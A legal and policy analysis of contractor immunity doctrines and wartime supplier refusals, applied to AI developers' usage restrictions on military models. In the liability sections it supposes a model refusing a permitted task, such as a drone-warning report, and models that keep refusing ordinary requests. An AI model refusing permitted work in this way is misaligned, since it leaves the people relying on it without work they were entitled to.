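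The government contractor defence comes from Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless under water. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards, so the manufacturer could not have obeyed both the contract and the duty that the father wanted state law to impose. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

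1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner. If the government specifies only how much an air conditioner must cool, the manufacturer can still include a safety feature that state law requires, and it is liable if it doesn't. An older, related rule from Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940) protects a contractor that does what the government validly authorised. The company in that case had built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders and washed away part of a neighbour's land.

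Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. In the test used by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, a suit against a military contractor generally cannot proceed if either the military had direct control over the contractor or a decision would require judges to question "actual, sensitive judgments made by the military".

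The borrowed servant defence is an ordinary rule of employment law. If one employer lends a worker to another, and the borrower directs the work, the borrower is liable for the harm the worker does. A contractor that uses this defence argues that the Army borrowed its staff. If the defence succeeds, the victim may recover nothing from either, since the Army is usually immune.

### Saleh v. Titan and the site manager's veto

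The command-authority test came from lawsuits over Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where American soldiers and contractors abused detainees in late 2003. The military had too few trained people, so Titan supplied interpreters and CACI supplied interrogators. Former detainees and the widows of others sued both companies in *Saleh v. Titan Corporation*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2009.

The trial judge had protected a contractor only if its employees were under the military's "direct command and exclusive operational control". Titan met that standard because its interpreters worked as soldiers "in all but name". CACI did not, because its interrogators were under what the judge called "dual oversight". They had to report abuse to the company as well as to the military, and the company gave them advice and feedback. CACI's site manager also said he could prohibit interrogations that were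 inconsistent with the company's ethics policy.

The site manager's power is the closest parallel in these cases to a usage restriction, because a private company claimed the right to keep its people out of some military work on ethical grounds. His power went further than a fixed exclusion, because he was at the prison and could apply the policy to a particular interrogation.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling against CACI by two votes to one. The majority thought that requiring "exclusive" military control was too strict, because a contractor's limited influence over an operation does not remove the reason for keeping lawsuits off the battlefield. It held that courts must dismiss a claim if the contractor was "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority", and found that both companies met this test.

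A developer could cite the result, because the court found that the military had kept command even though the company's site manager claimed an ethical veto. But the majority did not analyse the veto; it explained only why the reporting and the advice did not detract from military control. So the case gives developers some support, but less than a holding on the veto would have.

The majority's argument about incentives also helps developers. If courts treated a company's reports of abuse as evidence that it controlled the operation, companies would have a reason not to report abuse. Likewise, if officials treat a supplier's warnings and limits as an attempt to take command, the supplier has a reason to keep quiet about what its product does badly.

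Judge Merrick Garland dissented, pointing out that the Act expressly excludes contractors and that nobody claimed the military had ordered or authorised the abuse. He also relied on the Pentagon's position that contractors are outside the chain of command. An Army regulation from 1999 left companies to supervise their own employees. The majority had looked instead at how people worked together inside the prison. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Saleh v. Titan Corp* page.

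### The lawsuits against KBR

KBR ran bases and supply convoys for the US military in Iraq and Afghanistan, and soldiers or their families sued it many times. The results depended heavily on who had decided how to do the work.

In Carmichael v. KBR (2009), an Army sergeant suffered catastrophic brain damage when the KBR fuel truck he was escorting in Iraq rolled over. His wife said the driver had been careless. But the military had set the convoy's route, its speed and the distance between vehicles, and the Eleventh Circuit concluded it could not judge the driver without judging those choices. It dismissed the case under the political question doctrine.

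In Taylor v. KBR (2011), a KBR worker turned on a generator while a Marine was working on the wiring at a base near Fallujah, and the shock badly injured the Marine. KBR supervised its own staff, so the Fourth Circuit found that the military did not directly control KBR. KBR still won because it planned to argue that the Marines were at fault for installing their own backup power, and a court would have had to decide whether that military decision was reasonable.

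Harris v. KBR (2013) arose from the death of Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth, who was electrocuted in a shower at his quarters in Baghdad. His parents blamed KBR's maintenance of a water pump. The Third Circuit adopted the command-authority test from Saleh but let the suit continue, finding that the military had not retained that authority over KBR's maintenance work. The contracts described the results the Army wanted and left the methods largely to KBR.

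The largest group of cases concerned smoke from open pits where KBR burned waste, and water it supplied to bases. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit also adopted the command-authority test and sent the cases back for more evidence. It refused to give KBR immunity merely for "staying within the thematic umbrella of the work" the government had authorised. The evidence then showed that military commanders had made the main decisions about the pits, and in 2018 the court upheld the dismissal of the suits under the political question doctrine.

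A dismissal does not necessarily mean that the military controlled the contractor's work. In Taylor, the court found that the military did not directly control KBR's work, but it dismissed the suit anyway because KBR planned to blame the Marines.

### Al Shimari v. CACI

Another group of Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in Virginia in 2008. Their case lasted 18 years and contains the best evidence in any of these lawsuits that contractors gave orders to soldiers.

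The contract put CACI's interrogators under the direction of the military intelligence chain of command, and an organisation chart showed them in "Tiger Teams" with soldiers, reporting to a military section leader. But according to the Fourth Circuit's opinion of March 12, 2026, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, later evidence revealed a "command vacuum". The military did not adequately supervise the interrogators, who told military police to abuse detainees to make them talk. CACI's Virginia headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003, and the company did nothing to stop it.

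In an earlier appeal in 2016, the same court had told the trial judge to consider actual control, not only formal control. It also held that the political question doctrine does not protect unlawful acts, even if the military directed them. CACI therefore faced a jury in April 2024, but that trial ended without a verdict. In November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. The men did not claim that CACI's interrogators had abused them personally. Fortune (2024) reported that CACI blamed "a group of military police" and planned to appeal.

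On appeal, CACI argued that the military had controlled its interrogators so closely that they were borrowed servants. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one and rejected each of CACI's defences. The majority noted that CACI had claimed derivative immunity under the Yearsley rule without ever arguing that the government authorised the specific acts in question.

The detainees then lost on a ground unrelated to command. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims under international law in US courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Cisco v. Doe that judges may not create new claims under the statute. At most three claims survive from the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights, and violations of safe conduct. The detainees argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, according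 to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). In a second *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* ruling, on August 28, 2026, the Fourth Circuit vacated its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

The March opinion is therefore no longer law, so it is not authority on contractor defences. The August ruling did not accept those defences either, and it did not question the evidence of what happened in the prison.

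### Hencely v. Fluor

On Veterans Day in 2016, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb walked towards a crowd at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan. Army specialist Winston Hencely stopped him to ask questions, and Nayeb set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base. The military had a policy of hiring Afghans, had vetted Nayeb, and knew that he had once been involved with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to escort workers like him and keep them in "constant view" outside their work sites. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, that he used them to build the bomb, and that he had gone undetected for nearly an hour before the attack. It named Fluor's "complacency" as the primary contributing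 factor.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. The Fourth Circuit dismissed his claims under the command-authority test, even though it assumed that Fluor had broken the military's instructions. The Justice Department supported Fluor in the Supreme Court and argued that contractors should be immune whenever a claim arises from both combatant activities and acts within the scope of the contract.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Fourth Circuit's test "sweeps too broadly" and that the Court's precedents did not support the Justice Department's rule. The exception for combatant activities protects the government's own decisions. If it can protect a contractor at all, he reasoned, it does so only where the act in dispute "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision. The military had not decided to leave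 Nayeb unsupervised, so the suit could go ahead. Thomas compared the contract to the air conditioner in Boyle, as Judge Garland had done in 2009.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the officers who had cleared Nayeb, so a jury would have to judge how the military had weighed security against its aims in Afghanistan. His concern is reasonable, since KBR had used much the same tactic in Taylor. But the majority's rule better fits the reason for the immunity, because a contractor that disobeys the military can hardly say that a lawsuit over its disobedience interferes with the military's choices.

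### Which tests survive

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the Court's decision abrogates the command-authority test in the Third, Fourth and D.C. Circuits. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as a change from a categorical rule to a "conduct-specific inquiry". Courts now begin with the act that caused the injury and who decided on it, rather than with the contractor's place in the operation.

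| Rule | Position after *Hencely* | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Command-authority test (*Saleh*) | Rejected | Not available |
| Combatant activities exception | Helps a contractor, if at all, only with the military's own decisions | The military chose the act that caused the harm |
| *Boyle* | Survives | Government specifications, a model that met them, and a warning of known dangers |
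| *Yearsley* | Survives | The government validly authorised the act |
| Political question doctrine | The Court did not discuss it | Direct military control, or a need to judge sensitive military decisions |
| Borrowed servant | The Court did not discuss it | The military directed the employee's work |

Koohi probably survives in its result. Sailors fired at the airliner, so the act in dispute was the military's own.

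The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore a broad immunity by statute, as it already has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, or exclude contractors from the exception altogether.

### How the surviving tests apply to a developer

None of these cases involved an AI model, so applying them to developers requires inference. A developer that decides for itself how its model behaves will struggle to use most of the defences.

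Boyle protects a contractor only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the feature that caused the harm. A general-purpose model is closer to the Supreme Court's example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, because the Pentagon asks for a capability and the developer decides how to train for it. The Court added that a supplier of a stock model generally gets no protection. Claude Gov is not quite a stock product, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it, but testing a finished product is different from specifying its design. Anthropic would have to show that government officials had considered and approved the particular feature, such as a tendency to refuse questions about explosives.

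The problem is sharper under OpenAI's agreement, because the company says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards around its models on classified networks. If one of its filters wrongly blocked a request and someone died, OpenAI would be answerable because it controlled the filter, and it could hardly claim that the block was the military's decision.

OpenAI's cleared engineers could be in a different position from its software. If an officer in a targeting cell decides each day what an engineer works on and how, OpenAI could argue that the military has borrowed her. After Al Shimari, an assessor should check who actually directed her work, regardless of the organisation chart.

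A developer's defence is strongest when the harm came from how the military used the model. Anthropic can't see the prompts that officers send to Claude Gov and doesn't help choose their tasks, so if a commander picks a bad target with the model's help, the choice is still the commander's.

### Why losing immunity is different from holding command

Fluor lost its immunity because it had decided for itself how closely to supervise its workers, and had done so badly. That did not mean Fluor commanded Bagram, and the maker of the air conditioner does not command anyone because it is liable for leaving out a safety feature. When a court finds that an act was the contractor's own, it establishes who made one decision, possibly on a matter as routine as plumbing, but not that the contractor held command.

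The government could still find some support in this law. If a refusal is the developer's own act and not the military's, then a private company has made a decision that affected an operation, which is part of what people mean by an operational veto. But a finding of liability does not show whether the decision stopped the operation, whether the commander had another way to act, or whether anyone at the company knew about the mission.

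In the older cases, "command" also has a special meaning. The majority in Saleh wrote that, where a contract specifies only results, "the military could not retain command authority" over the contractor. The judges meant that the military does not direct the contractor's employees in their work, not that a contractor with discretion takes command away from the military. For example, a general still commands a base where a caterer on a performance-based contract decides how to cook.

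The parties' incentives differ too. A contractor facing a large verdict, like CACI, wants to show that the military controlled everything. In the dispute over Claude, the government stressed how much Anthropic controlled, because this supported its case for excluding the company as a supply chain risk. An assessor who uses statements about control from a damages suit should check what the speaker stood to gain from them.

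Judges designed all of these rules to settle who pays for an injury, not to define command. In Al Shimari, CACI's interrogators told military police what to do to prisoners, which comes much closer to exercising command than any usage restriction does. Yet the jury had to decide whether the interrogators had joined a conspiracy, not whether they had exercised command, and the case ended over the reach of the Alien Tort Statute of 1789.

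### Who answers for a refusal

Suppose the officer's headquarters uses a model to sort reports of incoming drones. The model declines to process one report, the warning goes out late, and a soldier dies. Under a Supreme Court rule from 1950, his family generally can't sue the government for an injury connected with his service, so they sue the developer.

The family would first have to show that the developer owed the soldier a duty of care. That would be difficult if the contract excluded this use from the start, because tort law rarely obliges a business to provide help it never agreed to provide. The developer would blame the commander's choice to rely on the model even though officials had accepted the exclusion. A court might then dismiss the case for the same reason as in Taylor.

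The family's case is much stronger if the contract permitted the task and the model refused it because of its training. The developer would then have failed to provide a function it had agreed to provide, and no official would have ordered the refusal. The contract might also have required "minimal refusal rates", a phrase from an OpenAI document that The Intercept obtained. If so, a model that kept refusing ordinary requests would have departed from the government's instructions, much as Fluor did. The developer might reply that the Pentagon had measured the refusals and accepted them. That would help show that the military knew the risk, but it would probably not satisfy the Boyle test.

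An employee who refuses a request for an exception knows about the operation, which makes his decision look worse to a jury. But he is still withholding something the contract excluded, so the family would have trouble showing a duty. They would have less trouble if the company had cut off a working model during the attack, because it would have taken away a service the soldiers were relying on. The government could also claim for breach of contract.

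In each case the developer would be held liable as a supplier, if at all. The commander would still have to explain the death to his superiors. This supports one of the government's complaints, that a company can make an operation harder and bear none of the responsibility for the result. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to a manufacturer that never bid for the contract.

### Who answers for a permitted use

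Suppose the headquarters uses the model as the contract allows. The model ranks a group of vehicles as likely missile launchers, an officer approves a strike, and the strike kills a family of farmers on their tractors.

The survivors can't sue the United States, because the strike was a combatant activity. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military compensate some foreigners it has harmed, but it doesn't cover harm from the military's own combat operations. The most the survivors can get from the government is a condolence payment, which is at the military's discretion.

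Whether they can sue the developer depends on what they say it did wrong. If they say the strike should never have happened, they are challenging a military decision, and a court would probably dismiss the claim, as in Koohi. If they say the developer trained the model so carelessly that it could not tell a tractor from a launcher, they are challenging a design choice that the government did not make, and that claim has a better chance after Hencely. The developer would answer that the officer should have checked, and the court might decide that it could not judge her without judging the military.

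If the suit got past that point, a developer in a state with the same rule as South Carolina could have to pay all of the damages for a strike that an officer approved. Justice Alito explained that under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military shared the blame, because the military is immune. The developer might also have to defend itself under the law of the country where the strike happened. Alito thought South Carolina's ordinary rule pointed to Afghan law as it stood in 2016.

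Under Boyle, a supplier must tell the government about dangers that only the supplier knows of. Amodei's email saying that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare is such a warning. It would help the developer, but it would not be enough by itself, because the government must also have approved the specifications.

Alito worried that contractors would weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might decide years later. Some may already be doing so. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within a week of the decision that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their approach to risk and their prices. A developer that could be held liable for a mistaken strike has a commercial reason to keep an unreliable model out of strikes, even if it has no moral objection to autonomous weapons.

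## When suppliers and allies have withheld support in wartime

The lawsuits over contractors depended on who had made a harmful decision. Wartime refusals of support are closer to the dispute over Claude, because a company or government with no authority over another country's soldiers declined to give those soldiers something they wanted. In each case an assessor needs to know what was withheld, who decided, whether they applied a standing rule or decided during an operation, what happened militarily, and what the state did next.

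### Starlink near Crimea, September 2022

Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink within months of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which runs the satellite network, gave Ukraine the first terminals for free. In September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones had no Starlink connection near the coast, and the attack failed.

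Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first reported that Musk had secretly told his engineers to switch off Starlink coverage. According to DW's *Ukraine* (2023), Musk replied that the area had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book, gave a slightly different account from Musk's in its correction. The Daily Wire quotes the correction, according to which Musk "had already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, and refused to restore it when Ukraine asked.

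Snopes (2023) pointed out that this did not explain why the area had no coverage. Musk blamed US sanctions on Crimea. If sanctions were the whole reason, SpaceX was obeying the law and had little discretion. But Musk also said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". An adviser to Ukraine's president answered that civilians and children were dying because of the refusal.

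The corrected accounts agree that Musk knew the target, weighed the likely consequences and refused a request about one attack. This matters most for judging control because it is case-by-case approval, similar to the telephone calls for exceptions that the Pentagon says Anthropic proposed. An article in Fortune (2023) concluded instead that Ukraine had tried to get SpaceX to change the rules of engagement, and not the reverse. The article fairly describes who asked for a change, but Ukraine asked only because a private company decided where the service worked.

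SpaceX had no military contract at the time, so its refusal broke no promise. The refusal mostly delayed Ukraine, whose sea drones attacked the fleet at Sevastopol on October 29.

### The shutdown around Kherson

A Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025) describes a more serious incident from the same autumn. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was then trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav "stalled entirely" as a result.

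SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The people who described the order were anonymous and did not agree on its exact date. Two named Ukrainians remembered losing service, one for several hours and the other for several days. A drone specialist said the connection failed as troops moved forward, which would also have happened if SpaceX had left its coverage boundary at the old front line. But the three insiders said coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia, which counts against that explanation.

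If they are right, SpaceX withdrew a working service without warning, during an offensive, from soldiers who had no comparable alternative. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. Musk had been talking to US officials about the risk of nuclear escalation, and had asked whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink. He therefore seems to have known about the offensive, though nothing in the report shows that he knew about Beryslav. One of the three said the order let him take "the outcome of a war into his own hands". That overstates the order's effect, because Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

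SpaceX also had a more general limit. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. This limit is much like Anthropic's usage restrictions, but SpaceX could enforce it from California during the fighting.

### The Pentagon contract of 2023

In response to the outage, Ukraine tried to win Musk over, and the United States hired SpaceX to provide communications for Ukraine. The Pentagon confirmed the contract on June 1, 2023 but withheld the terms and price, according to Defense News (2023). A research firm later put the contract's value at $537 million.

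According to Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*, Isaacson said that the sale of equipment and services to the US military meant Musk "no longer controls the geofencing" (the setting that determines where terminals work) or the terms of use. Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk gives control of some Starlink equipment and services to Pentagon* (2023) reported that Musk had also told Isaacson he would follow a directive from US officials. Both statements are weaker evidence than the contract itself. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she had asked officials in classified briefings who controlled Starlink's use in Ukraine and had not received answers, Dennis (2023) reported.

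US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that commercial systems without assurances of availability were "not something we can rely upon in wartime" (Copp, 2023, *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*). He treated this as a problem to solve in future Air Force contracts and did not suggest that Musk had exercised command.

### Maxar, March 2025

An ally can lose access to a service even when a government controls it. Ukraine received some satellite images from Maxar, an American company, through a US government programme. In March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly in the Oval Office, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. It also suspended Ukraine's accounts in the imagery programme. Maxar said the US government had made the decision, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,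 which runs the programme, confirmed it.

The suspension cut off image access for every Ukrainian account, whatever the operation, with almost no warning. Ukraine could still buy or borrow images from elsewhere, though probably fewer and more slowly. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to accept a ceasefire proposal.

When Maxar cut off Ukrainian users, it was carrying out US officials' decision about their country's support for Ukraine, so the company itself vetoed nothing. Whether a company or its government decided to cut off a service matters a great deal to the question of command, even if it would hardly have mattered to a Ukrainian analyst who lost access. An assessor who finds that a service stopped must therefore still find out who ordered the stop.

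### The Starshield speed limit, October 2026

That question is still open for the latest disruption in Ukraine. On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian drone units found that their terminals for Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, lost connection above a certain speed. In Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's president said the restriction slowed drones that relied on the terminals. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026) reported that the outage hampered military communications and that the Pentagon funds Starshield, which SpaceX operates.

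*Starlink in Ukraine* (2026), a running account by the newsletter America 2.0, recorded claims on October 14 that units had cancelled some missions. Zelensky blamed both SpaceX and the United States, and said he did not know whether "somebody pushed" Musk. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits. The Pentagon and the White House had not commented, and no document showed who had ordered the cap.

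Musk later gave a reason that sounded more like a supplier's. According to *'Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service'* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said Ukraine's military had broken the terms by using the civilian system for offensive drone attacks, and that the loophole was now shut. His statements may concern different services, since *Ukraine's Satellite Disruption Exposes a Central Risk of Modern Warfare* (Schneid, 2026) reported restrictions on both Starlink and Starshield. If Musk is right about Starshield, the speed cap was a government decision, like the one about Maxar's images. Closing the civilian loophole, by contrast, looks like a company enforcing a usage restriction during a war.

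The speed cap shows how a general rule can single out one kind of use. It doesn't mention drones, and a soldier in a trench keeps a working connection, but an attack drone can't fly slowly enough to stay connected. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a complaint from US allies outside Ukraine: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

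### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service much more slowly and publicly. From 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in a Dutch data centre. The Guardian and two partner outlets reported this on August 6, 2025. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

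Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) defended the decision in words close to Anthropic's, writing that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers.

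Microsoft applied a standing rule to a surveillance programme and did not time its decision to disrupt a particular raid. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also discussed the suspension with the defence ministry and let the ministry argue that its use complied with the terms. Investigators never opened the ministry's files and worked from Microsoft's own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

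A host can therefore enforce a restriction without reading what its customer stores, because it can see what the customer uses and can close the account. It can do this only on its own servers. Microsoft (2025) said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Anthropic was equally unable to enforce restrictions on Claude Gov this way.

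Microsoft's cut-off seems to have done little operational harm. Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Israeli military officials told reporters that they had backed up the data and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF" (Berger 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). The officials had reason to play down any harm, but the early transfer makes their claim believable. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit and left most of its contract intact.

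Israel then reduced its dependence on Microsoft. By May 2026, defence units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which are believed to have less freedom to cancel their agreements unilaterally. The ministry still wanted Office and Windows, and both sides expected to renew the Microsoft contract on a smaller scale, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

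Microsoft came closer to an approval role in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, when it gave Israel emergency help, outside its ordinary contract, to find and rescue hostages. It gave this help with "approval of some requests and denial of others", so people at a private company were deciding during a war which government requests to grant. Microsoft hasn't published the requests, so outsiders can't tell whether a denial stopped a rescue or only withheld something the rescuers didn't need. Because the help was extra, Israel lost nothing it had been promised when Microsoft denied a request.

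### Google's departure from Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

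Google finished its existing Project Maven contract but withheld future work, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers. The Pentagon found them, and Palantir later built its Maven Smart System for the programme. Some officials and commentators called Google's decision unpatriotic, but it left commanders with the tools they already had. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and it later joined the companies supplying AI to the Pentagon.

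Leaving at the end of a contract is the mildest refusal among these cases and the closest precedent for a developer that declines to train another version of a military model.

### National caveats in Afghanistan

Allies refuse each other more often than suppliers refuse armies, and they have developed procedures for it. One is the national caveat, a restriction a government places on how a coalition may use the troops it lends. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had dozens of these. Some barred troops from leaving a region without their government's permission, and others barred them from offensive operations.

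Germany kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north of Afghanistan. When heavy fighting broke out in the south in 2006, NATO commanders asked for reinforcements, and most governments whose troops were elsewhere declined to move them. At a summit in Riga that November, the allies agreed to help one another in emergencies, but several kept other limits on how their troops could be used. American, British, Canadian and Dutch troops did much of the fighting in the south. In 2008 Canada's parliament agreed to extend its mission in Kandahar only if another country sent about a thousand soldiers to help.

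A caveat can also decide the outcome of a single operation. German press reports from 2008 described special forces who tracked down a Taliban commander they suspected of organising a deadly bombing. Their rules allowed them to kill him only if he posed an immediate threat, and he got away. Troops from another country might have been free to shoot. The soldiers knew their limits when they set out, so nobody in Berlin had to know about the mission for the caveat to affect it.

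A developer's fixed exclusion can cost a commander something he badly wants in the same way.

### Red cards and the airfield at Pristina

In a coalition headquarters, a senior officer from each contributing country may hold a "red card", the authority to refuse to let that country's forces take part in an attack. The officer checks proposed targets against national law and policy. Britain and Australia had such officers at the American-led air headquarters during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

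A country that uses a red card usually withholds its own aircraft, crews or bases, and the headquarters can then give the target to another country. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, governments had more power, because an objection could keep a sensitive target off the alliance's list. Even then, the United States flew some missions outside NATO's command structure.

The best-known refusal came just after that campaign, in June 1999, when Russian troops reached the airfield at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, wanted to block the runway. Mike Jackson, the British general who led the force in Kosovo, refused and told Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. The British government supported Jackson, and NATO did not block the runway. Jackson knew which operation he was stopping, and Clark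 had no other force ready to block the runway without allied agreement.

### How doctrine treats a refusal, and why an ally is different

Allies can refuse in this way because, under NATO doctrine, a government that lends troops to the alliance keeps full command of them. It transfers only a narrower authority, such as operational control, which lets a NATO commander direct the troops for particular missions or in a particular area. A caveat limits that transfer from the start, and a red card lets a national officer enforce the limits one target at a time. Under US doctrine on multinational operations, the President likewise never gives up command of American forces that serve under a foreign general.

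An ally that plays a red card exercises command only over its own forces. Doctrine treats the loss to the coalition as a planning problem and advises commanders to learn each country's limits before they assign tasks.

An ally that uses a red card withholds its forces, while Anthropic withholds a product if it keeps Claude out of autonomous weapons. By the doctrine's logic, Anthropic's refusal is further from command than the ally's. The government can respond that allies may refuse because they are sovereign. Their soldiers risk their lives, their governments answer to voters, and under international law a state can share responsibility for an unlawful attack that it knowingly assists. On this view, a company that wants a red card is asking for a privilege of states without those responsibilities.

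This is the government's best use of the comparison, and it is persuasive against a company that reviews individual missions. It is less persuasive against a fixed exclusion, because any seller, not only a state, can decline to sell something. Berger gives a reason to welcome some refusals by companies. Courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, which can leave a supplier as the only outside check. But Berger also doubts that companies are well placed to judge such matters. Musk's fear of nuclear war in 2022 illustrates both points. Some senior US officials shared his fear, so it wasn't foolish, but nobody had chosen him to weigh it against Ukraine's need to recover its territory.

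### What turns a refusal into an operational veto

Refusals that stopped an operation differ in four ways from those that only inconvenienced someone. Entries for the Kherson shutdown assume that the Reuters account is correct.

| Case | Substitute available in time? | Warning? | Decision about one operation? | Did those who refused know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Apparently not | No | Yes | Yes |
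| Kherson, 2022 | No | No | Aimed at part of one offensive | Of the offensive, probably |
| Maxar, 2025 | In part | Almost none | No | Not relevant to a general suspension |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | Seven weeks of public scrutiny | No | Only of the surveillance programme |
| Starshield, 2026 | Not at once | No | No, as far as anyone has shown | Unclear |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Yes | About nine months | No | No |
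| German rules in Afghanistan | Other countries' troops | Yes | No | No |
| Pristina, 1999 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Gov's exclusions | Other vendors, according to Hegseth | Yes, in the contract | No | No |

Whether the military can find a substitute in time matters most, because a refusal it can work around does not stop the operation. Warning matters mainly because it gives the military time to find a substitute. Unit 8200 had moved its data elsewhere before Microsoft acted, while the Ukrainian crews near Sevastopol learned of the gap in coverage when their drones were already at sea.

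The lack of a substitute and of warning determines how much harm a refusal does, but it isn't evidence that anyone vetoed the operation. On July 24, 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed "across the entire front". Soldiers lost as much as they would have in a deliberate shutdown, although nobody had chosen to interrupt their operations.

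A veto also requires a decision about a particular operation by someone who knows what it is. That decision makes the supplier or ally a judge of whether the operation should go ahead. Musk's refusal over Crimea and Jackson's at Pristina have all four features, so both are operational vetoes. But Jackson held a military command and had his government behind him, while Musk held no office and, by his own account, acted on his own view of the danger.

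A written exclusion does not put anyone in Musk's position. But if an officer planning a drone strike had to phone the company for an exception on the night of the strike, the person who answered would be in much the same position as he was.

### Whether dependence alone gives a supplier command

The government can make its argument without relying on a phone call. It can argue that if a headquarters can't fight without a company's product, every operation needs the company's continued consent, and that anyone whose consent is necessary shares control. Starlink is the best evidence for this view. In 2025 an industry analyst told Reuters that no existing system could replace it, and countries including Italy and Taiwan worried about giving one man that much power over their communications.

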